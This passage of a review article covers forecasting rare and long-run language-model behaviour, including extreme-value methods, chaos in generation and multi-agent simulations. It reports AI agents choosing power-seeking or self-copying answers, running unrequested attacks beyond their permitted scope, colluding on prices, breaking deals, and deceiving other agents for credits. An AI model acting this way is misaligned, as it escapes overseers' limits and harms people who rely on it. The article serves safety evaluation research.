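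Farid measured this exponent for the forward pass of two small Pythia models, treating each layer as a step. After training, it was about 1.1 per layer in the six-layer model and 0.58 in the 12-layer one. In both models, a small difference along the most sensitive direction grew about a thousandfold from the first layer to the last, compared with roughly 200-fold before training. Part of this growth comes from the activations themselves getting larger. The exponent also describes only the worst case, and the growth can't continue beyond the six or 12 layers of the pass.

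In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made changes as small as rounding errors to the numerical representation of a prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and recorded the final activations. The smallest changes were usually rounded away and had no effect. Somewhat larger ones could cause sudden jumps in the activations, and the size of these jumps depended on rounding rather than on the direction of the change. Once the changes were large enough, their effect outweighed that of the rounding errors.

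These jumps rarely change which token the model chooses. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the average gap between the two top-scoring tokens stayed the same to four decimal places. The dramatic results came from a near-tie that the researchers created by adjusting the prompt "The capital of France is". When they tested a fine grid of tiny changes around it, about 16% of neighbouring points differed in which token scored highest. Even someone who knew the model's state to ten digits could not have predicted the top token there. This difficulty arises only in near-ties, and most token choices are not that close.

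### Divergence over generated text

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made a tiny change to the representation of the prompt in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, running at temperature zero, and compared the resulting texts. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first, and the difference inside the model sometimes shrank. Then the two runs produced different tokens, and the distance between them jumped.

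This is strong sensitivity to initial conditions, but it does not look like the smooth exponential growth in the definition of chaos. Exponential curves fitted the distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent, so they used the number of tokens before the first split instead.

How much extra precision helps a forecaster depends on whether a small error stays about the same size or grows exponentially. If it stays about the same size, it can change a choice only when the top options are nearly tied. An error ten times smaller can then change only about a tenth as many choices, so the first split typically takes ten times longer to occur. Under exponential growth, the same improvement would delay the split by only a fixed number of tokens. If errors do stay about the same size, more precise arithmetic would therefore postpone the first split much more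 effectively than better measurements postpone the failure of a weather forecast. None of these studies tested this prediction, and it would be weaker if errors grew between near-ties.

Jaca and colleagues also showed how the difference spreads by limiting each token to a window of recent tokens. With some windows of intermediate length, the runs never separated, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually split. An agent normally keeps its instructions in context throughout a run, so it would resemble the long-window case.

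The clearest evidence of chaos comes from a different process. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, gave models a fixed prompt followed by a single input $x$. Instead of choosing one token, the loop took the average of all the tokens' numerical representations $e_t$, weighted by their probabilities $p_t$, and used that as the next input:

$$x_{n+1} = \sum_t p_t(x_n)\, e_t.$$

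A tiny difference can persist and grow smoothly because no step forces a choice between tokens. Jones found positive Lyapunov exponents in three model families, with models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The loop either repeated itself or behaved chaotically, depending on the temperature and a fixed vector added to the activations.

Rounding affected chaotic loops far more than repeating ones. In the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped into batches altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only seven of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time predicted from their exponents, so a forecaster can work out how long a forecast of one of these runs will last, but can't predict the run's exact course after that.

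Some recent methods feed averaged tokens back into a model, so the result has practical relevance. But Jones states that ordinary generation is a different system because it samples a token at each step and its text keeps growing.

In a November 2026 review, Farid writes that the Lyapunov exponent "has not been measured for language models". Farid is referring to ordinary generation, with tokens as the steps, so the statement does not contradict Jones's measurements or Farid's own. A table in the same review lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. The two claims are compatible because Jaca and colleagues measured divergence without obtaining a reliable exponent, and Jones measured exponents in the modified loop.

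It is also unclear what the exponent would mean for ordinary generation, because its definition needs derivatives and a chosen token either stays the same or changes completely. A test would have to use another measure of distance and give both runs the same random draws, so that sampling doesn't make them diverge first. Current evidence supports calling generation sensitive to small differences, but not assigning it a rate of exponential growth.

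### Forecasting how runs will differ

Sensitivity does not prevent forecasts of how many runs will do something. Farid gives an unusually exact example with repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over. At temperature zero, GPT-2 fell into such a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. At a low temperature $T$ above zero, the chance of leaving during one repetition is about

$$r \approx m\,e^{-\Delta/T},$$

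where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in score between a token of the loop and an alternative, and $m$ is the number of alternatives with that gap. With one alternative and a gap of 2, the chance is 1.8% at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.03% at 0.25.

The gap usually grows over the first few repetitions, which makes the loop harder to leave, and then levels off. Farid calculated the chances of escape from the scores in a single run at temperature zero, without the low-temperature approximation, and compared them with samples of 128 runs. The predicted and observed shares of runs still in the loop never differed by more than 0.07. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the share of runs that will have escaped, though chance still determines when a particular run escapes.

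This works because the text inside a loop is known in advance. Agents have no such fixed path, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a network to estimate from the conversation so far how much two future runs would disagree. The quantity it estimates is

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions of two independent runs $t$ turns after state $s$. The distance $d$ is 0 for equivalent actions, 1 for contradictory ones and 0.5 for anything in between, and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later turns less weight. Rewording an answer adds nothing to $U$, whereas calling a tool with incompatible instructions does.

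They then fine-tuned agents to keep this estimate low. The spread of a progress score between runs, divided by the score's average, fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 30.9% on one benchmark and 50.5% on the other. The agents' final progress improved in all eight. A higher average lowers this ratio even when the spread stays the same, so part of the reported gain in consistency may be a gain in performance.

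## Rare behaviours forecast from small samples

Ten runs are enough to roughly estimate the rate of a behaviour that occurs about half the time, but they give almost no information about one that occurs once in a million attempts. If one query in a million makes a model misbehave, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a deployment with a billion queries will produce about 1,000 cases. If all 1,000 test answers are harmless, the result is still compatible with a misbehaviour rate of 0.3%, or three million bad answers in a billion, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

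A behaviour can have a rate of one in a million because every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, or because one query in a million produces it every time. These cases differ in the queries' elicitation probabilities. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a model's sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A test with one answer per query mostly misses this difference, because a query with an elicitation probability of 1% and one with a probability of one in a billion will both almost certainly get a harmless answer.

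Many queries that look safe have a small chance of eliciting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but 74.0% got at least one harmful answer when the team sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of entirely safe requests would get at least one flag.

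### Extending the line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that had not occurred in testing. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test queries. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Otherwise, sample many answers and count.
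2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The conversion stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 1:

| Elicitation probability | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 90% |
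|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3.03 | −2.63 | −1.93 | −1.53 | 0.37 | 2.25 |

A score can be any number, so every extrapolated score converts back to a valid probability, whereas a line drawn through the probabilities would eventually pass 100%.

If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the fitted line is

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

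$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

$Q_p(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, so it is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ queries.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 queries and the line passes through a score of −2.0 for the top 1% and −1.5 for the top 0.1%. Then $a \approx -4.61$ and $b \approx -13.8$, and every tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by 0.5.

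| Queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 37% |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each test query, the chance of seeing no failure would have been more than 95%. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a failure about one time in five. This forecast is rough because ten points leave the slope uncertain by at least 30%, even if the tail is perfectly straight. A slope of 0.35 per tenfold increase in queries would give 11%, and a slope of 0.65 would give 29%.

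The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. The highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share above $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi) = 1 - e^{-\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ are constants. Far out in the tail $\epsilon$ is tiny, so $1 - e^{-\epsilon} \approx \epsilon$ and $\ln S(\psi) \approx -(\psi - \mu)/\beta$, which is a straight line. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores belong to this type. Jones and colleagues argue for it by a loose analogy with the way a model's error falls as training continues, so the case for the line depends mainly on how well it fits.

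### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they chose 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, and measured how likely Claude models were to reveal a particular piece of harmful information. For misaligned actions, they generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under each prompt, chose a multiple-choice answer that involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere.

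The test sets had between 100 and 1,000 queries. For most forecasts, the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 queries, so the largest deployment was 900 times the size of the smallest test set. This ratio is the basis for the claim that the forecasts work across up to three orders of magnitude.

The team compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and reads the extremes off that curve. They forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad answer when each query is asked once:

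$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance that at least one query elicits a rare behaviour can be high even if no single query is likely to. For 100,000 independent queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues report the average errors as powers of ten, which the table converts into factors. A factor of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

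| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The baseline does badly on the shares because most of the queries its curve is fitted to are far from dangerous, and the curve may not match the few most dangerous ones. The errors in the fourth row are small partly because many of the highest probabilities there were already large, which leaves little room for error on this scale. When no system prompt in the test set had exceeded 50%, the typical error rose to a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline.

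Forecasts of the worst misuse query from 1,000 test queries were typically wrong by a factor of 16 to 29. With only 100 test queries, the method was no better than the baseline at predicting the worst of 10,000 queries, and both were wrong by a factor of more than 100. It did better at the largest gap, forecasting from 100 queries to 90,000, where it was typically wrong by a factor of 22 and the baseline by a factor of almost 600. But each substance had only 100,000 queries in all, so forecasts at that size could be checked against at most one deployment set per substance and model.

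These misuse probabilities are for one exact sentence, but a model can reveal the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the team sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 for deployments of up to 10,000 queries, compared with a factor of about 3 when assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the rise above 50% three times out of four.

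It is less clear whether such forecasts improve decisions. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

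Real deployments are also much larger than the simulated ones. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as in the longest test by Jones and colleagues, and any error in the slope adds up with each one. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the graph.

### Queries unlike those in the test

The forecast assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. In the misuse experiments this was true by construction, because one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction.

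Real queries are more varied than test queries. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a query's elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They also report that extreme value theory gave accurate forecasts for queries outside their test set, so the method can work even when wording varies. But the test set has to contain the kinds of wording that people will use.

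Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the method's errors come from. For the highest score in deployment, they show that approximately

$$\text{forecast} - \text{outcome} = T + C - G.$$

$T$ is chance error, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method appears to assume that a typical query has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of beating the highest of 1,000 test scores, but on a logarithmic scale the top score is usually rarer than that. This may be why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst misuse query were too low. For a developer worried about safety, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low.

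$C$ appears when the tail is curved. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

$G$ appears when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. A deployment of a million queries would contain about 20. The test scores could lie on a perfect line without revealing that such queries exist. The fine-tuned GPT-4o models show how much one kind of prompt can matter, since they rarely gave misaligned answers until a prompt asked for Python formatting.

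Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting replies that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, 250 test prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 others that was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times as large. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but the eleven results are better evidence about ordinary use than the misuse experiments are, because people wrote the prompts for their own purposes.

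More test queries would help with this problem, but estimating each query's elicitation probability takes many samples. Angell and colleagues needed fewer because they sampled from an altered version $q$ of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They corrected for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. It reduces the sampling needed per query, but it can't add kinds of query that nobody thought to include.

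### Retraining, adaptive users and long runs

These forecasts assume that the model stays fixed, so they may not hold after retraining. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a small language model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, while changing it as little as possible otherwise. The model had a secret password and instructions not to reveal it. After 200 steps, its ordinary replies had barely changed by a standard measure, but its highest probability of revealing the password had fallen by a factor of about 400. This change was an improvement, but it shows that the tail of a model's scores can shift greatly while its everyday behaviour stays nearly the same. Developers therefore need to measure the scores again after updating a model. Nobody appears to have tested whether the tail for one model predicts the tail for another trained from a different seed.

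Adaptive users choose each query after seeing the answer to the last one, so their queries are not independent and soon stop resembling the test set, which violates two of the forecast's assumptions. A forecast for 100,000 random queries is a poor guide to what happens when someone improves a single query fifty times, because that person is deliberately searching for the rare queries that produce the behaviour. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with users' actual queries. This would detect gradual changes in what people ask but might miss the first success of a new attack.

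Even when the forecast average rate is right, dependence between queries changes the chance of seeing any bad answers. If a million independent queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. If bad answers instead come in groups of 100, perhaps because users copy a successful prompt from one another, the expected number is still one, but the chance of seeing any falls to about 1%. A developer would then probably see none for a long time, then 100 at once.

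A long-running agent violates the same two assumptions even without an attacker. Each step begins from text, files and tool results that earlier steps produced, so the agent's 500th input depends on the previous 499 and may not resemble any input in a test of single queries. If the agent also keeps notes that alter its later behaviour, the system changes during the run even though its weights stay fixed.

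One remedy is to treat a whole run as a single answer. The query is then the starting task, and its elicitation probability is the chance that a run of a given length shows the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute published rates over repeated runs in September 2026. It found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

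Developers can measure rates this high by counting. Tail extrapolation is meant for much rarer failures, but it takes a lot of agent time when runs are long. Estimating the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 tasks from 100 runs each would take 100,000 runs, or about 270 years of agent time if each run lasted a day, and 100 runs cannot reliably detect a probability much below 1%. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to an agent, but its task was to cross a small grid without stepping on traps, so they could calculate its expected performance exactly instead of sampling. Nobody appears to have checked such a forecast against long runs of language-model agents. Even whole runs are independent only if the agents work separately rather than reading one another's messages for days.

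## Agent populations left running for days

Agents that read one another's messages count as a single run, however many there are. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack that nobody had planned. This was a real collective behaviour, but people have observed it only once, so nobody can estimate how often it occurs.

A long run also differs from many short ones because some changes last. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of breaking down permanently. Out of 365 separate one-day runs, three or four would break down, and each would lose at most a day's work. A single year-long run has a 97% chance of breaking down, and all the work after that is lost. A five-day test would show the problem only 5% of the time.

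The hazard rate may also change during the run. Agents keep notes, spend money, edit files and respond to other agents that do the same, so an early difference can change the conditions for the rest of the run. Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows how much early differences can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls settles in every run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. By contrast, in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, where no toss affects the next, the share of heads is between 47% and 53% in about 95% of runs.

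An urn's early draws help to predict its final share of red. If eight of the first ten draws are red, the final share has a 95% chance of being between 48% and 94%. If 75 of the first 100 are red, the range narrows to between 66% and 82%. But watching other urns, however many, shows only that any share is possible. To learn whether long-running agents are more like the coin or the urn, researchers have to run the same system several times.

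### One agent running a business

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent worked alone, running a simulated vending machine with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods, stock the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, typically used about 25 million tokens and ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could store unlimited notes. The table shows results for four of the models, all now old, with five runs each.

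| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its worth in only three of its five runs. Its average final worth was $2,218, but the two unsuccessful runs must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful ones averaged about $3,375. o3-mini made money in four of five runs, but much less of it. A person who did the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.

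In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and then failed to stock the machine. It announced that the business was closing, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. o3-mini broke down later and less dramatically. It spent long periods doing little except waiting for the next day, and its net worth fell at around day 150.

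Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which the agent's history outgrew its context window. Stored notes did not necessarily help either, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved one.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) detects such breakdowns from the entropy of an agent's recent tool calls. In its simplest form, this is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

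where $p_i$ is the share of recent calls that went to tool $i$. An agent that only waits for the next day has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its calls equally among four tools has an entropy of 2. A sudden change may show that a breakdown has started, but a forecast would need a signal that changes beforehand.

Newer agents do much better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, told Fortune (2026) that the company's real vending-machine agent had improved so much that it became "a bit boring". He has an interest in saying so, and one shop does not show how often such agents fail. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor benchmark lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refunds. Its headline score is the average bank balance over five runs, which can hide a failed run, as the older results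 show.

The latest version puts several agents in the same market. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that agents built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 exchanged emails and began to coordinate prices. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Each agent's income depended on what its competitors did, so tests of each model alone could not have fully predicted the result.

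### Five worlds of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger population for longer, in a simulation built by the researchers' employer, Emergence AI. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations and have over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and a description of its relationship with every other agent. It has to spend credits to restore its energy, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents can propose laws, which pass with 70% approval and can permanently change the town or remove an agent.

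The team compared five worlds over 15 days, with the same roles, rules and starting resources but different language models. Four worlds each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. Crimes here are punches, thefts and arson.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes as a share of actions | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
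| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | Few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | Moderate, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 4.2% for Gemini agents, 0.5% or less for the others | Most votes, approval near 55% | 15 |

The agents' instructions suggested some of the crime, so it was less spontaneous than it looks. They classed violence as criminal but also listed punching as a way for an agent to raise its influence. One role called for "physical confrontations", and another told the agent to take what it could. All five worlds had these instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed many.

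The abstract describes "radically different outcomes" from identical starting conditions, but the worlds ran on different models, so these outcomes do not establish sensitivity to initial conditions. Cellular automaton rules 90 and 110 also produce different patterns from the same starting row, because they are different rules. Only repeated runs with the same model can show whether small differences grow into different outcomes.

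### The missing repetitions

Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied while the qualitative behaviour stayed the same. If so, this is the paper's most important result for forecasting. It would mean that a developer could use earlier worlds with the same model to predict how a new one would generally turn out, even though individual conversations and crimes were unpredictable.

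The published evidence is too limited to confirm that repeated runs of the same world end similarly. The main results come from one run per world, which the team chose as representative, and the released logs also cover those runs. The appendices contain prompts, model versions, daily counts and log extracts, but not the number of repetitions or how much their results varied. If "several" repetitions means three, and all three Claude worlds survived, the chance of a different outcome could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

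The ten agents in a world can't make up for missing runs, because if they all die, their deaths may have a common cause, such as a feud that used up everyone's credits. If ten agents in separate worlds all died, that would be strong evidence of a high death rate.

What counts as the same qualitative behaviour is also unclear. The team assigned the labels itself, using a rubric that defines "collapse" as fewer than half of the agents remaining operational before the end. The GPT-5-mini and mixed worlds also meet that definition, but the team labelled them "dysfunction" and "complexity". The rubric requires an intact population for dysfunction, yet all ten GPT-5-mini agents died. "Complexity" covers cases that no other label fits well, so two mixed worlds with very different histories could both receive it. Publishing the number of survivors in every run would resolve much of this ambiguity.

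The same gap affects the paper's claim that agents adapt to the agents around them. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other, but 0.4% in the mixed world. For Gemini agents, the rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so this small fall could easily come from their roles or from chance. Grok's larger fall is more convincing, but it also rests on three agents in one world. Akkil and colleagues accept that their results illustrate what can happen and do not establish causes or rank the models.

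### What the first week could predict

Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week and that their final labels were essentially fixed by then. They conclude that early prediction looks achievable, though they did not test it.

A language model classified all 70,489 actions in the five worlds and flagged possible violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding. The daily counts of flagged actions overstate crime, because they include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, but they give a rough idea of its timing. The log covers 17 calendar dates, from 29 March to 14 April.

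| World | Flagged by 4 April | Flagged by 8 April | Flagged by 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 414 | All agents dead | All agents dead |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 249 | 547 | 1,018 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | No activity | No activity |
| Mixed | 127 | 410 | 600 |

By the end of the first week, the Grok agents were dead and activity in the GPT-5-mini world had stopped, so two of the five outcomes had already happened. Reporting them on day seven would have been much easier than forecasting them.

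In the other three worlds, the first week was a poor guide to later misconduct. Extending the first week's average daily rate in the mixed world would have given about 310 flagged actions by the end, half the actual number. The same calculation for the Gemini world would have given about 600, while the actual number was 1,018. In the mixed world, the count rose by 162 on 8 April, then by three over the last two dates.

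The Claude world had no flagged actions until 7 April, the tenth date. Akkil and colleagues compared its 29 flags with the credit records and found that 18 were false claims of having no credits, made to get credits from other agents. The other 11 belonged to experiments in which agents deliberately spread false information. The Claude world had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception of any world. Because an agent often repeated a lie to several others, the 29 flags represent only about six episodes. Six unrelated episodes at random times would all fall on the last eight dates only about 1% of the time. This suggests that deception became more common as the run went on, although some of the episodes were connected.

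Kade, an agent that ran on Claude, also changed late in the mixed world. It committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, which were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. A forecaster who knew about the fires might have expected some retaliation, but Kade's behaviour in the first week gave no sign of it.

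Observing the first week helps predict how a world will end only if worlds with the same model can end differently. If they always end the same way, the model's name is enough to predict the outcome before the first day. Also, with eleven indicators and only five worlds, someone who already knows the endings will almost certainly find an early difference that matches them.

A proper test would run the same model in many worlds with varied outcomes. The researchers would decide in advance what to predict, such as whether at least five agents will be alive on day 15, and when to make the prediction, such as the end of day three. They would leave out worlds that had already collapsed by then. They would fit a forecasting rule to some of the remaining worlds, test it on the others, and compare it with a forecaster who knew only how often that model's worlds collapse. If half of the worlds collapsed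 and the rule was right 80% of the time, about 20 test worlds would give an 80% chance of showing that it was better than guessing.

To test whether a run's outcome is already settled by day three, researchers could save the world's complete state on that day and restart it ten times with the same news and weather but new random draws. If all the copies ended alike, the outcome was probably settled by then, and a good enough measurement might have revealed it. If half of them collapsed, even perfect knowledge of that state could not have predicted whether a particular run would collapse, though it could have given the right odds.

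### Counting traffic jams

*Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) studies a simpler population and provides the repeated runs that Emergence World lacks. It put 22 simulated cars on a 230-metre ring road. A language model, GLM-4-Flash, controlled some or all of the cars, choosing a change of speed for each one every half second, and a conventional driving program controlled the rest. Each run simulated only five minutes, and a car's driver saw just the last five seconds of its history and could not communicate. The experiment therefore tests how agents without lasting memory affect one another.

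When the model drove all 22 cars, stop-and-go waves formed in every run. The drivers' choices were similar across three seeds:

| Choice | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 44.2% | 42.5% | 46.2% |
| Change speed | 52.9% | 54.4% | 50.9% |
| Change the gap to the next car | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

Each run contained 13,200 decisions. If these had been independent, the share in the first row would have had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across seeds. The observed standard deviation is 1.9 points, because cars caught in the same wave make related choices. The shares are still similar enough across seeds for a useful ensemble forecast.

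The starting state also had little effect on the later statistics of the fully model-driven road, which resembles climate in this respect. Qi and Guan compared a run in which one car started more slowly with a run in which all the cars started at the same speed. Over the last 90 seconds, the spread of speeds was 1.98 metres per second in one run and 1.99 in the other.

The individual cars were not predictable in the same way. Qi and Guan checked whether each car tended to speed up or slow down on average, and none of the 22 kept the same tendency across five runs. This is limited evidence, because random tendencies would give the same result about a quarter of the time, and the logs covered at most 22 seconds per run. But all the cars had the same model and instructions, so there was little reason to expect lasting differences between them.

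Outcomes became much less certain when the model drove only a few of the cars. Qi and Guan called a run congested if its average speed was below 7.53 metres per second and free-flowing if it was above 7.88.

| Cars driven by the model | Runs | Congested runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 22 | 3 | 3 |

With five model-driven cars, five runs flowed freely, six were congested and none fell in between. Qi and Guan chose the two limits after seeing this gap in their data, and one free-flowing run with four model-driven cars was just above the gap. But the spread of speeds also separates the two groups. With five model-driven cars, it was at most 0.82 metres per second in the free-flowing runs and at least 1.33 in the congested ones.

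Eleven runs with five cars under the model's control show that the outcome can depend almost entirely on the seed, although three runs with all 22 cars under its control would have suggested that the seed hardly matters. The effect of the seed could also vary between models in Emergence World, where consistent results for one model would not guarantee consistent results for another that is closer to collapse.

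Six of the eleven runs became congested, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 83%. That rate applies only to five-minute runs. If free-flowing traffic has some chance of breaking down in each additional minute, longer runs would produce more jams, just as longer runs of the program soups would produce more takeovers. The short runs could also be used to test early prediction quickly, since a forecaster could watch the first 30 seconds and predict which runs will jam.

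A forecast from a small population may fail for a larger one even when the mix of agents is the same. Qi and Guan doubled the length of the ring road and the number of cars, which kept the density the same. With the model controlling 27% of the cars, all ten runs on the small ring were congested, but none of the three on the large ring were. If size made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance about once in 300 times. Qi and Guan suggest that conventionally driven cars damp a wave, and that on the longer ring it passes a greater number of them before returning to where it started.
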